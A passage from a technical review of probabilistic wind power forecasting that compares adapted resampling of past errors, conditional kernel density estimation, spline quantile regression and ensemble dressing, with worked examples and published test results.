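The method moves any probability outside the physical range to the nearest limit. If the forecast is 0.05 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of the distribution lies below zero, so the method assigns a 16% chance to zero output. This removes the negative outputs that plain dressing can produce, but the farm may not actually be idle 16% of the time.

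Experts can use their judgement to choose the conditions. Pinson and Kariniotakis give the example of adding forecast wind speed as a second condition, with one range for speeds near the cut-off, at which turbines shut down to prevent damage. Near that speed, a wind farm's output can fall from full power to zero. Three ranges of power and two of wind speed make six samples, and the degree of membership in each is the product of the degrees for power and wind speed.

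### Whether the resampling adds anything

A simpler way to combine the two samples is to treat the weights as probabilities. Each low-power error gets a probability of 0.75/300 and each error from the next range gets 0.25/300, and the quantiles are read from the sorted list of all 600 errors. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool. Pinson and Kariniotakis consider their resampling scheme better for wind power, again based on the 2006 thesis, but give no figures.

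The example suggests that the difference has to be small. With the two error distributions above, about 3 of the 300 low-power errors (1%) and 51 of the 300 errors from the next range (17%) lie below −0.115. Simple mixing puts a probability of 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 17% = 5% below that value. In a resampled list, the expected number below it is 225 × 1% + 75 × 17% = 15 out of 300, which is also 5%. The same identity holds at every other value, so on average the resampled lists reproduce the simple mixture exactly:

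$$E\left[\hat F^{(b)}(x)\right]=\sum_i w_i\,\hat F_i(x),$$

where $\hat F_i(x)$ is the share of errors in sample $i$ that are no larger than $x$.

A single list will depart from this by chance. The number of errors below −0.115 varies between lists with a standard deviation of about 3.6, which moves the 5% quantile by about 0.013 of capacity. Averaging 50 lists reduces that noise to about 0.002. It also pushes the tail quantiles outward by about 0.002, because errors are sparser further out, so a list whose fifteenth error lies far out shifts the average more than one whose fifteenth error lies close in. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.007 that comes from having only 300 errors in each sample, even if those errors are independent.

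With 300 errors per sample, the forecaster could replace the random draws with a weighted sort and get nearly the same quantiles. The scheme might matter more with small samples, because rounding the number of draws becomes awkward (a weight of 0.05 and 30 errors would call for 1.5 draws) and averaging blends each quantile with its neighbours in the sorted list.

That blending is a mild form of smoothing, and its extent depends on the sample size rather than on a chosen bandwidth. Pinson and Kariniotakis decided against kernels because they considered their samples large enough not to need smoothing and a bandwidth one more thing to estimate. They left the use of kernels for further research.

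A weighted sort would still keep the method's main advantages, which come from its separate, self-renewing samples and overlapping ranges. *On-line Assessment of Prediction Risk for Wind Power Production Forecasts* (Pinson and Kariniotakis, 2004), which describes an earlier version of the method, gives the aim of the resampling as a confidence interval for a mean. This is the usual purpose of the bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from one's own data. An interval for the mean error would be far too narrow to contain individual outcomes. The paper's procedure, however, averages each extreme percentile across the redrawn samples, so it estimates the quantiles of single errors, which is what a forecaster needs.

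### The test at Klim

The main published test uses Klim, a 21 MW onshore wind farm in North Jutland, Denmark. Pinson and Kariniotakis had hourly measurements and point forecasts from March 2001 to May 2003. The forecasts came from three statistical systems, Sipreólico, AWPPS and WPPT, which all used the same weather forecasts. For confidentiality, they label the systems M1, M2 and M3 in the results without saying which is which.

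The first 2,000 forecast series supplied the error samples and the remaining 16,937 were used for evaluation, with lead times up to 43 hours. The forecasters divided predicted power into five equal ranges and used 300 errors per sample and 50 repetitions. *On the Quality and Value of Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Generation* (Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis, 2006) attributes settings of this kind to an earlier sensitivity analysis. Predicted power was the only condition because wind direction had shown no significant influence on the errors and the farm had reached cut-off only 14 times, too few to learn from or test on. The method's performance at Klim in storms, when output can collapse, is therefore unknown.

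For each input, the test compared 18 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, with the observed proportions. The average absolute deviation was 0.50 percentage points with M1, 0.32 with M2 and 0.47 with M3, and no quantile was off by more than 1.5 points. Pinson and Kariniotakis also applied time-adaptive quantile regression, which updates its equations as new data arrive, to the M2 forecasts, and its average deviation was 0.36 points. They warn that differences this small may come from the limited and correlated test record, so the gap between 0.32 and 0.36 does not show that either method is better. The two methods also had practically the same overall skill.

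An earlier comparison at the same farm slightly favoured quantile regression instead. Pinson, Møller and colleagues evaluated both methods on 14,685 series, using WPPT forecasts and a memory of 300 observations. Overall bias was 0.22 points for adapted resampling and 0.08 for quantile regression. On a score where zero is perfect and higher is better, adapted resampling got −0.65 and quantile regression −0.64, and quantile regression was slightly ahead at every lead time. Both gave 90% intervals about 19% of capacity wide for forecasts one hour ahead. Adapted resampling was sharper in the centre of the distribution and quantile regression in the tails, which may mean that a few extreme errors in the samples stretch the outer quantiles.

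Adapted resampling and quantile regression perform about equally well, so the argument for adapted resampling is convenience. Quantile regression takes 774 fitted models to cover 18 quantiles at 43 lead times, while adapted resampling needs 215 samples (five ranges for each lead time) and a sorting routine. This helps an operator who has to run the system unattended at dozens of farms, though it matters less now than when computing was expensive.

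The Klim intervals were slightly too narrow because quantiles below the median tended to be a little too high and those above it a little too low. The 2004 version of the method had the same fault at five Irish wind farms, where intervals meant to cover 85% of outcomes covered between 81.05% and 84.87% over a year.

Pinson and Kariniotakis explain that intervals built from a model's past performance leave out the additional uncertainty of predicting new data. This explanation is incomplete, because each error in the archive already came from forecasting data the point forecasting method had not seen. If the 300 errors were independent and tomorrow's error came from the same distribution, the 5% and 95% quantiles would be almost exactly right on average, but real errors meet neither condition. At Klim, more than half of all forecasts were below 20% of capacity, so the 300 errors for the lowest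 range came from less than 25 days on average. Such a short period contains only a few weather systems, and the next one may be unlike any of them.

Stathopoulos, Galanis and colleagues (2018), in *A methodology for optimizing probabilistic wind power forecasting*, compared error histories of 20, 60 and 100 days at four small wind farms on Crete and concluded that a short history can leave out whole types of error. They therefore started with 20 days and extended the history in each range of power until the errors had a standard deviation above 30% of capacity, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They also filtered out systematic errors. Their intervals contained the outcome more often than intervals from the raw errors did, but their CRPS was worse, so by that score the gain in coverage did not make up for the loss of sharpness. A longer history also makes the method slower to adapt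 when the forecasts change.

A more serious doubt is that the Klim figures average deviations over all lead times and all levels of predicted power, whereas the purpose of keeping separate samples is to get the uncertainty right at each level. The earlier comparison suggests that the problem may lie at low predicted power. Both methods stayed close to the nominal proportions except at the 5% and 10% quantiles. Pinson, Møller and colleagues attribute these deviations to low forecasts, for which the distribution is strongly skewed and the lowest quantiles are close to zero.

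Equal ranges may make this worse. When the lowest range runs from 0 to 20%, a forecast of 3% is dressed with errors from forecasts of 10% or 15%, and many of those errors would take its output below zero. The method allows narrower ranges at the bottom of the scale, so any such problem would come from the settings rather than the method. Because the 2010 results are pooled, they cannot show how well five equal ranges worked for the lowest forecasts.

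### What the dressed forecasts were worth

Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis estimated the method's financial value by simulating a Danish wind farm's participation in the Dutch electricity market in 2002. They compared bidding the point forecast with using the adapted resampling distributions to choose the bid with the lowest expected penalty. For each of the three point forecasts tested, dressing raised the year's revenue by 5 to 6 percentage points of what perfect forecasts would have earned and cut penalties by about a third.

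The gain came from shifting imbalances toward shortfalls, even though the energy that the producer had to settle at penalty prices rose from 47–50% of production to 61–62%. A surplus cost an average of €10.93 per MWh that year and a shortfall only €4.03, so it paid to bid high and fall short more often.

In the first quarter a shortfall cost €0.33 and a surplus €16.22, so the best bid was the 98% quantile. In the second quarter it was the 89% quantile. In the second half of the year the two penalties were almost equal and the best bid was close to the median, where a dressed forecast adds little to a point forecast. Most of the extra revenue therefore probably came from the first six months. The simulation assumed that the producer knew each quarter's average penalties in advance and was too small to affect prices.

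These results support dressing in general more than they support adapted resampling. Any reasonable estimate of an upper quantile would have captured part of the gain, and the simulation did not include a simpler method of finding quantiles for comparison.

### Adapted resampling in daily operation

Adapted resampling has had more practical use than most methods of its kind. The 2004 version became part of a forecasting system installed in Ireland, Crete and Madeira. The later version became a module of ANEMOS, a wind power forecasting platform that grew out of an EU-funded project. Its users included SONI, the transmission system operator for Northern Ireland, and AEMO, which runs Australia's electricity market and system. For both, the module produced intervals for every wind farm in the operator's area and for several groups of farms. *Wind Power Forecasting* (Madsen, 2013) still lists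 resampling among the methods the Danish group considered for estimating uncertainty, alongside quantile regression, corrected ensembles and stochastic differential equations.

Working from past errors alone is useful when forecasting the total output of several farms. Suppose two farms each have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 MW. The error of their combined output has a standard deviation of 2.1 MW if the two errors are uncorrelated and 3.0 MW if they are perfectly correlated, and real farms lie somewhere in between. Adding the two farms' 10% quantiles gives the 10% quantile of the total only if the errors are perfectly correlated. Dressing the combined forecast with its own past errors requires no separate estimate of the correlation, because those errors already reflect it.

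Curtailment and maintenance are harder. Pinson and Kariniotakis suggest scaling the intervals to the available capacity, which suits maintenance better than curtailment. If a fifth of the turbines at a 21 MW farm are out, the available capacity is 16.8 MW, and an interval from 0.25 to 0.60 of capacity runs from 4.2 to 10.1 MW instead of from 5.3 to 12.6 MW. This is sensible for maintenance because losing a fifth of the turbines removes roughly a fifth of the output at any wind speed.

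Scaling works much less well when the operator orders the farm to stay below a fixed limit. The worked example at the start had five equally likely outcomes: 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. If the operator caps the farm at 0.40, the higher outcomes drop to the cap, so the five become 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, and the farm has a 60% chance of running exactly at the limit. Scaling everything by 0.40 would instead give outcomes between 0.10 and 0.24, well below what the farm will produce. It is better to move the probability beyond the limit onto the limit, as the method already does at zero and full power.

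An error recorded while the farm's output was capped reflects the cap. If it enters the sample, it will distort the intervals for weeks, or for months in ranges where new errors replace old ones slowly. The forecaster has to discard such errors or replace the measured output with an estimate of what the farm could have produced.

### A distribution only as sharp as the forecast beneath it

Pinson and Kariniotakis acknowledge that working from past errors also limits how narrow the distributions can be. If the point forecasts have large errors, the dressed distributions will be wide, and more careful resampling cannot narrow them without spoiling their calibration. At Klim, the choice of point forecast visibly affected skill, with M1 giving better distributions at the shortest lead times and M2 at longer ones. The choice between adapted resampling and quantile regression made almost no difference.

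An operator who spends money on better point forecasts also gets sharper distributions, without changing the dressing. But because of this dependence on the point forecast, Pinson and Kariniotakis advised that future methods should model the distribution directly from the weather conditions instead. They advised this even though much of the appeal of their own method, adapted resampling, was that operators could keep the point forecasting models they had spent years improving.

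## The case for smoothing the error distribution with kernels

Adapted resampling gives every error in a range of predicted power the same weight, except where two ranges overlap. Supporters of kernel methods object that similarity is a matter of degree, so a past error should count for less the further its forecast was from today's. They also put a kernel on each error, which turns a list of quantiles into a continuous density.

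### From past cases to a conditional density

Write $x$ for whatever the forecaster knows at issue time, such as the predicted power, and $e$ for the forecast error. The density of the error under conditions $x$ is the joint density of the two divided by the density of the conditions alone:

$$f(e\mid x)=\frac{f(e,x)}{f(x)}.$$

Kernels can estimate both parts from $n$ past cases. For the joint density, each past case $(x_i,e_i)$ gets the product of two kernels, with bandwidth $h_x$ in the direction of the conditions and $h_e$ in the direction of the errors. For the density of the conditions, it gets the first kernel only:

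$$\hat f(e,x)=\frac{1}{n h_x h_e}\sum_{i=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h_x}\right)K\!\left(\frac{e-e_i}{h_e}\right),\qquad \hat f(x)=\frac{1}{n h_x}\sum_{i=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h_x}\right).$$

Dividing one by the other cancels $n h_x$ and leaves a weighted sum of kernels on the errors:

$$\hat f(e\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,\frac{1}{h_e}K\!\left(\frac{e-e_i}{h_e}\right),\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h_x}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{x-x_j}{h_x}\right)}.$$

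Statisticians call the $w_i$ Nadaraya–Watson weights. Replacing $e$ with $y-\hat y$ gives the density of the output. If there are several conditions, the forecaster multiplies one kernel for each, so a past case has to resemble today in every respect to get much weight. (Wind direction needs a circular kernel, because 350° and 10° are only 20° apart.)

Suppose today's forecast is 0.30 and the archive holds four cases. With Gaussian kernels and $h_x=0.10$, the weights are:

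| Past forecast | Error | Distance from today's forecast, in bandwidths | Weight | Today's forecast plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 1.5 | 15.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.5 | 42.2% | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.5 | 42.2% | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | +0.20 | 3.5 | 0.1% | 0.50 |

With $h_e=0.05$, the density is about 3.2 at an output of 0.30 and about 0.05 at 0.50. Equal weights would have made the density at 0.50 equal to 2.0, but the one large error gets little weight because it came from a day when the farm was expected to run at more than twice today's level.

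Many published kernel forecasts put the second kernel on past outputs instead of past errors. The outputs in these four cases were 0.10, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.85. With the same weights, they average 0.25, while today's forecast plus the errors averages 0.27. The past forecasts had a weighted average of 0.28, slightly below today's 0.30, so the past outputs are a little low as a guide to today's. Using errors corrects for that difference. However, past outputs always lie between zero and capacity, while a forecast plus an error may not.

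### Choosing the two bandwidths

If both bandwidths in the example are too narrow, say $h_x=0.02$ and $h_e=0.01$, only the two middle cases count and the density becomes two spikes, at 0.20 and 0.35. At the point forecast of 0.30, the density is about 0.0001. A forecaster who issued this density would be using two days of data to claim near certainty that the point forecast was wrong.

Widening $h_x$ to 1 gives each case between 24% and 25% of the weight, so the large error from the windier day counts about as much as the others and the forecast is hardly conditional. Widening $h_e$ to 0.20 while keeping $h_x=0.10$ spreads each error so widely that a tenth of the probability lies below zero output, although the lowest of the four dressed outcomes is 0.20.

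The forecaster can choose the bandwidth by optimizing a proper score on cases that were not used to estimate the density. Each case used in the estimate has a kernel centred exactly on it, so the log score on those cases would keep improving as the bandwidth shrank towards zero. With hourly data, holding out a whole later period is safer than holding out single hours, because the hours on either side of an omitted hour share its weather.

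In *Forecasting Wind Power Quantiles Using Conditional Kernel Estimation*, Taylor and Jeon (2015) used kernels to estimate densities of power output for one Spanish and two Greek wind farms. They used past output from a moving window of six months and conditioned on wind forecasts, as in Jeon and Taylor's *Using Conditional Kernel Density Estimation for Wind Power Density Forecasting*. They used the third quarter of each record to tune a bandwidth for wind, a bandwidth for power and the rate at which old data lose weight, then tested on the last quarter. Minimising the average CRPS gave a power bandwidth of 0.021 of capacity.

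They also tuned all three settings separately for each quantile, using the quantile score. The best power bandwidth was 0.010 for the 75% quantile, 0.065 for the 95% quantile and 0.090 for the 99% quantile. This increase makes sense, because the upper tail has few observations and each has to cover a wider range. Separate tuning cut the average score from 105 to 91 for the median and from 33 to 28 for the 95% quantile (in thousandths of capacity), and barely changed the others. Nearly all of each gain came from a single farm, though: Sotavento for the median and Aeolos for the 95% quantile. With separate settings, each quantile also comes from a different density, so two quantiles can cross.

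Tuning is slow as well. Taylor and Jeon needed about two days of computing to tune each set of three settings. Haben and Giasemidis (2016), in *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression*, reported that a search over three settings took more than a day during an electricity demand competition with weekly deadlines, so they shortened the history and tuned on a single week. Switching later to a better search routine raised the method's average improvement over the competition's benchmark from 47.4% to 48.7%, so a kernel method's measured performance depends partly on the quality of the bandwidth search.

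### Giving old cases less weight

Farms expand, turbines wear and forecasters replace their weather models, so old errors gradually become less relevant. A kernel forecaster can multiply the weight of each past case by $\lambda^{a}$, where $a$ is its age and $\lambda$, the forgetting factor, is slightly below 1. With hourly data, a factor of 0.999 halves a case's weight every 29 days, and a factor of 0.99 halves it in less than three. The forecaster doesn't have to keep the archive, because each new case can update the joint density directly:

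$$\hat f_t(e,x)=\lambda\,\hat f_{t-1}(e,x)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{h_xh_e}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_t}{h_x}\right)K\!\left(\frac{e-e_t}{h_e}\right).$$

The density of the conditions updates in the same way.

Bessa, Miranda and colleagues (2011), in *Time-adaptive quantile-copula for wind power probabilistic forecasting*, tested forgetting on a simulated expansion of wind capacity. They used 2006 data for 15 hypothetical sites in Illinois with a combined capacity of 5.19 GW, and kept two sites, totaling 0.83 GW, disconnected until October. They fitted the model to January–August and tested it on September–December. Without updating, output exceeded the 95% quantile 13.6% of the time instead of 5%. A forgetting factor of 0.999 reduced this to 8.6%, and 0.995 reduced it to 11.5%. At 0.99 the deviations were larger than without updating, because the estimate became numerically unstable.

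At a real wind farm in the US Midwest, forgetting factors equivalent to windows of 2,738 and 1,000 cases worked best, and one equivalent to 200 cases worked worst. Each daily weather forecast covered many hours, so 200 cases amounted to only about five days of weather.

Adapted resampling handles calm spells by keeping a separate sample for each range of power. When cases are instead discounted by age, calm spells are less of a problem than they might seem, because Nadaraya–Watson weights are relative. After a calm month, every high-power case has lost weight, but so has the sum that divides them, so a new high-power forecast draws on those cases in almost the same proportions as before. If that sum is close to zero, however, a few recent cases from quite different conditions can dominate the result.

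Bessa and colleagues avoid the division by rewriting the conditional density as

$$f(y\mid x)=f(y)\,c(u,v),$$

where $f(y)$ is the density of output under all conditions (climatology) and $u$ and $v$ are the ranks of $x$ and $y$ among past values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The function $c$, called a copula density, measures how much more common a combination of ranks is than it would be if the two quantities were unrelated. If an output of 0.10 is four times as common as usual after forecasts like today's, its density is four times the climatological one. The forecaster estimates both parts with kernels.

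Ranks also make a single bandwidth more workable. Most forecasts at a typical farm are for low power, so a single bandwidth in shares of capacity is often too wide at the bottom of the scale or too narrow at the top. A bandwidth in ranks covers roughly the same number of past cases everywhere. But the ranks need their own forgetting factor, much closer to 1. Bessa and colleagues used 0.9999 at the Midwest farm because smaller values gave very poor results.

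Haben and Giasemidis gave more weight to demand on days at a similar time of year, whichever year they came from, and this worked better than steadily discounting older data. Wind power errors also vary with the season, so a similar scheme might suit them, though it would adapt slowly to a new weather model.

### Keeping the density between zero and capacity

A Gaussian kernel extends without limit in both directions, so one centred on an output of 0.02 with a bandwidth of 0.05 puts 34% of its probability below zero.

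The simplest repair is to cut off that 34% and scale up the rest so the total is one again. This truncation moves the kernel's mean from 0.02 to about 0.05, and the truncated density still gives no probability to an output of exactly zero, even though wind farms produce nothing for many hours.

Adapted resampling moves the excess probability to the limit, and a kernel forecaster can do the same. The kernel then implies a 34% chance of an idle farm. That chance would be 16% with a bandwidth of 0.02 and 42% with a bandwidth of 0.10, so it depends on a smoothing setting rather than on how often the farm was idle. A better method estimates the chance of zero output directly, as the combined weight of the past cases with no output, and smooths only the remaining cases. The forecaster should then compare methods with the CRPS, since the log score cannot compare a probability at a single point with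 a density.

The third approach is to use kernels that fit the range. Bessa and colleagues use a beta kernel, which the statistician Song Xi Chen proposed in 1999. Combined with Nadaraya–Watson weights it gives

$$\hat f(y\mid x)\propto\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\;\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(y_i;\ \tfrac{y}{h}+1,\ \tfrac{1-y}{h}+1\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Beta}(y_i;p,q)$ is the height at past output $y_i$ of a beta distribution, which is confined to values from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on the output $y$ at which the forecaster wants the density. With $h=0.02$, the kernel for $y=0.5$ is a nearly symmetric bell with a standard deviation of 0.07. For $y=0$ it is highest at zero and falls away to the right. No probability leaves the range, and the smoothing is gentler near the limits, where outcomes crowd together.

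The resulting curve does not integrate to exactly one, so Bessa and colleagues divide it by its integral. They also point out that the beta kernel is inconsistent when output has a nonzero probability of being exactly zero or exactly full power, meaning that its estimate does not converge to the true distribution as data are added. Dividing by the integral doesn't fix this, so estimating those probabilities separately would still help. Beta kernels also suit output better than errors, because the limits on the error change with every forecast. If the forecast is 0.30, the error must lie between −0.30 and 0.70.

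### Results against spline quantile regression

Juban, Siebert and Kariniotakis (2007), in *Probabilistic Short-term Wind Power Forecasting for the Optimal Management of Wind Generation*, used kernels to estimate the full density of wind power output. According to Taylor and Jeon, they conditioned on wind speed and direction from a weather model. In preliminary results, the method performed about as well as the best existing ones. Juban, Kariniotakis and Fugon (2007), in *Probabilistic short-term wind power forecasting based on kernel density estimators*, estimated a separate density for each lead time and tested the method on data from several wind farms.

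Later studies compared kernels with spline quantile regression, which Bessa and colleagues regard as the most widely used probabilistic method in the wind industry. In *Time Adaptive Conditional Kernel Density Estimation for Wind Power Forecasting*, Wang, Bessa and colleagues (2012) combined Nadaraya–Watson weights with a forgetting factor and kernels chosen for wind power data. They judged the kernel method better than spline quantile regression on calibration, sharpness and skill score at two US wind farms with different wind behaviour.

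The kernel method and spline regression differed only slightly in the 2011 study by Bessa and colleagues. The test on the Illinois data (before the simulated expansion) was closest to dressing, since it conditioned only on the point forecast. Both methods kept every quantile within 5 percentage points of its nominal proportion, and the method with the better skill score varied from one lead time to the next. At the Midwest farm, where the conditions were forecast wind speed and direction and the lead time, the largest deviation was under 6 points for the kernel method and about 8 for spline regression. Spline regression gave slightly sharper forecasts, and the kernel method had a slightly better skill score at most lead times.

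These calibration figures come from a single winter, 22 November 2009 to 20 February 2010. If the 91 days are treated as independent cases, the standard error of the proportion below the median is about 5 points, so a gap between 6 and 8 points is weak evidence for either method. It is fairer to say that kernels matched spline regression than that they beat it.

### Fitting each error quantile by regression

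Spline quantile regression also smooths across conditions, but without a density. Nielsen, Madsen and Nielsen proposed it in 2006 as an addition to an existing wind power forecasting system, so, like dressing, it starts from the errors of a separate point forecast. It models each error quantile as a sum of smooth functions of the conditions:

$$Q_\alpha(e\mid x)=\beta_0(\alpha)+\sum_j\sum_k \beta_{jk}(\alpha)\,b_k(x_j).$$

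The $b_k$ are cubic splines, fixed curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The regression fits a weight on each spline for each condition $x_j$ by minimising the total quantile score over past cases. The issued quantile is the point forecast plus the fitted error quantile.

Each quantile needs its own regression, but one regression can cover different lead times. Nielsen, Madsen and Nielsen pool the errors from different lead times and include lead time as a condition. With this approach, the Klim comparison would have needed 18 regressions instead of 774. The regression also adds the effects of the conditions, so it assumes that wind direction has the same effect at every wind speed unless the forecaster adds a term for the combination. Multiplied kernels handle such combinations automatically, but they need past cases for each one.

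The fitted quantiles can cross because the regressions are independent. Suppose the fitted 5% quantile of the error is $-0.04-0.15\hat y$ and the 10% quantile is $-0.02-0.20\hat y$. At a forecast of 0.20 they are −0.07 and −0.06, which is the correct order. At 0.60 they are −0.13 and −0.14, so the 10% quantile is below the 5% quantile, which is impossible. Haben and Giasemidis sorted the quantiles of their demand forecasts to fix this. Sorting takes little computation, but frequent crossing in one part of the forecast range suggests that there are too few cases there to tell the quantiles apart.

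Taylor and Jeon compared their kernel methods with a simplified error regression that used ordinary polynomials instead of splines. The point forecast was crude, the median of a density built from the previous 24 hours of output. The average quantile scores over lead times of 1 to 72 hours, in thousandths of capacity, were:

| Quantile | Kernel density, tuned once | Kernel density, tuned for each quantile | Regression on errors |
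|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 25% | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| 50% | 105 | 91 | 113 |
| 75% | 104 | 101 | 91 |
| 95% | 33 | 28 | 28 |

The regression did about as well as the kernels, except that it was worse at the median and better at the 75% quantile. This is respectable for a method that started from such a weak point forecast. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the smoothing, because the kernel methods also used simulated future winds.

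The regression's calibration looks much worse. Only 3% of outcomes fell below its 25% quantile, and almost none below its 5% quantile. The lower limit on output may explain some of this. Taylor and Jeon had to move a sizeable number of the regression's quantiles back inside the physical range, and no output can fall below a quantile of zero. On calm days even a perfect method would have a 5% quantile of zero, so it would look miscalibrated if only outcomes strictly below the quantile were counted.

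### Whether the extra bandwidth is worth it

Pinson and Kariniotakis's decision not to smooth is reasonable for quantiles in a range with many errors, because a bandwidth that gives a good-looking density can be too wide for a producer who needs one quantile. Suppose 300 independent errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The 5% quantile of the sorted errors has a standard error of about $0.12\sigma$. A common rule of thumb for density estimation sets the bandwidth at $1.06\,\sigma\,n^{-1/5}$, or $0.34\sigma$. Smoothing with that bandwidth would widen the distribution and move the 5% quantile outward by about $0.09\sigma$, which would cancel much of the gain from a smoother curve.

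The objection that kernels add another parameter to estimate applies only to the bandwidth on the error axis. Adapted resampling also smooths across conditions, and its user must choose how wide the ranges are, how far they overlap and how many errors each sample holds. Spline regression similarly requires choosing the number of spline functions. All of these methods need an estimate of how similar two situations must be for errors from one to inform the forecast for the other.

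Haben and Giasemidis compared classes with smooth weights, using electricity demand rather than forecast errors. One of their kernel methods sorted past demand into 168 classes, one for each hour of the week, and used only the matching class. Another used every past hour, with weights that decreased with distance in the weekly cycle. The classes improved on the competition's benchmark by an average of 44.6%, and the smooth weights by 47.4%, or 48.7% with a better bandwidth search. But in the final task, which covered December, the classes scored better than the team's more elaborate combination of smooth kernel weights and quantile regression.

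Smoothing across conditions should help most where cases are rare. If one forecast in fifty falls in a range near full power, adapted resampling needs about 20 months to fill its sample for that range, and the forecasting model may have changed by then. A kernel forecaster can use fewer, more recent errors from that range and add some from slightly lower forecasts. Some smoothing on the error axis is also easier to justify with so few cases, because the 5% quantile of only 30 sorted errors depends on the lowest one or two.

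The tails are harder to estimate. Bessa and colleagues point out that they are critical for a cautious system operator, who may want the probability of a power shortfall to be around 0.1%. A sorted list of 300 errors can't resolve a probability below 0.33%. A kernel density gives a figure for any output, but beyond the largest past error the figure comes from the shape of the kernel. With 300 equally weighted errors and a Gaussian bandwidth of 0.05, the probability of an error at least 0.20 beyond the largest one is at most about one in 30,000 even if all the errors are close to the largest, and about one in ten million if only that error is near. A record of 300 errors is too short to justify such small probabilities. Wider kernels in the tail, which Taylor and Jeon's tuning favoured, make the forecast less overconfident there, but a reserve requirement at the 0.1% level still needs a much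 longer record or an explicit assumption about extreme errors.

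## The case for dressing every member of an ensemble

The methods described so far estimate a forecast's uncertainty from the errors of earlier forecasts. Conditioning improves the estimate, but two days with the same conditions still get the same distribution. Suppose a wind farm's point forecast for noon is 0.50 on both Monday and Thursday. On Monday, every member of a weather ensemble, converted to power, is close to 0.50. On Thursday, half the members are near 0.10 and half near 0.90. A method that conditions only on lead time and predicted power gives both days the same distribution.

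Roulston and Smith accept that a forecaster could in principle also condition past errors on the state of the atmosphere. But the atmosphere has so many possible states, and returns to each so rarely, that the archive would contain too few similar days. An ensemble instead uses the weather model to estimate how predictable the current state is. In their experiments with Lorenz-95, a small set of equations that behaves loosely like the atmosphere, dressing a single forecast with its past errors gave distributions that were too narrow when the system was hard to predict and too wide when it was easy.

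Each ensemble member still needs a kernel, because a finite set of runs leaves gaps and every run shares the model's faults. Supporters of ensemble dressing disagree mostly about how wide to make the kernel.

### Counting the same error twice

Dressing every ensemble member with the past errors of a single forecast makes the distribution too wide, because it counts uncertainty about the starting state of the atmosphere twice, once in the spread of the members and once in the errors. Suppose a single forecast has an error variance of 0.0100, of which 0.0064 comes from uncertainty about the starting state and 0.0036 from faults in the model. An ensemble that samples the starting states well has a variance of 0.0064. Dressing each member with the full error variance of 0.0100 gives a total variance of 0.0164, so the standard deviation is 0.128 instead of 0.10, or 28% too large. The correct kernel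 here has a variance of 0.0036, which is a standard deviation of 0.06.

Nobody observes the two parts separately, so Roulston and Smith estimate the smaller one from the "best member", the member closest to what happened. They record only that member's error for each past ensemble, then dress every member of a new ensemble with random draws from these errors.

The best member has to be close to the outcome in more than the quantity of interest. With 51 members, one of them will often have nearly the right temperature on day four by luck, after getting the weather wrong on every other day. Its tiny error would say little about the faults of the model. They therefore measure the distance between member $i$ and the outcome over many variables at once,

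$$R_i^2=\sum_{k}\frac{(x_{i,k}-y_k)^2}{S_k^2},$$

where $x_{i,k}$ is the member's value for variable $k$, $y_k$ is the observed value and $S_k$ is the standard deviation of that variable. The variables can be different places, different quantities or the same quantity at different lead times. To judge how many are enough, they add one more and count how often the identity of the best member changes.

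For temperatures at Heathrow, from the 51-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the share of such changes fell quickly as the forecast period lengthened from one day to four, then settled at just over 20%. Picking the best members over all ten days produced dressed ensembles that scored better than dressed single forecasts beyond four days ahead at all four European stations tested. Picking them on day-four temperature alone made the kernels for day four too narrow, and in most cases the dressed ensemble scored worse than the dressed single forecast.

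The spread of the ensemble mattered much less at short range. In the first days at Heathrow, the best member's error was larger than the spread, and the two were comparable only by about eight days. A wind producer bidding a day ahead would therefore get most of the width of the distribution from past errors, even with an ensemble. A physical ensemble isn't always better at longer range either. Biegert, Koster and Lerch (2026), in *Probabilistic Benchmarks and Post-Processing for Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, found that statistically corrected forecasts from data-driven weather models can beat the ECMWF ensemble up to a week ahead for some variables.

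### Choosing the width to match the variance

Wang and Bishop (2005), in *Improvement of ensemble reliability with a new dressing kernel*, propose a different way of setting the width. They object that the best-member method doesn't require the dressed ensemble to have the right spread, and in general the spread is wrong. Xuguang Wang's doctoral thesis sets out this objection in full.

Dressing with best-member errors can add too much variance even to a perfect ensemble. Suppose two members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with a variance of 1. No dressing is needed to get the variance right. But the closer member still misses the outcome, with a mean squared error of about 0.90 if the distribution is normal, so dressing raises the variance to about 1.90. A large ensemble with too little spread has the opposite problem. If there are hundreds of members, one of them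 is close to almost any outcome, so the best-member errors shrink towards zero and dressing adds almost nothing to the spread.

In *Ensemble Forecasting with the Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter*, Wang (2004) confirmed with 10,000 simulated cases per setting that the dressed ensemble could be too wide or too narrow, depending on the number of members and on how far the raw spread fell short. Among ensembles with more than one member, only one size gave the correct spread for each shortfall.

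The alternative starts from a property that a good dressed ensemble must have. If the outcome behaves like one more dressed member, then the average squared distance between a dressed member and the outcome must equal the average squared distance between two dressed members. Let the members on a given day come from a distribution with mean $\xi$ and variance $s^2$, and let the kernel have variance $q$. Two dressed members differ by $2s^2+2q$ on average, in squared terms. A dressed member and the outcome $y$ differ by $(\xi-y)^2+s^2+q$. Setting the averages over a season equal gives

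$$q=\overline{(\xi-y)^2}-\overline{s^2}.$$

The forecaster knows only the average $\bar x$ of the $K$ members, which misses $\xi$ by a random amount with variance $s^2/K$. Allowing for this, and writing $s_K^2$ for the sample variance with divisor $K-1$, the kernel variance is

$$q=\overline{(\bar x-y)^2}-\left(1+\frac1K\right)\overline{s_K^2}.$$

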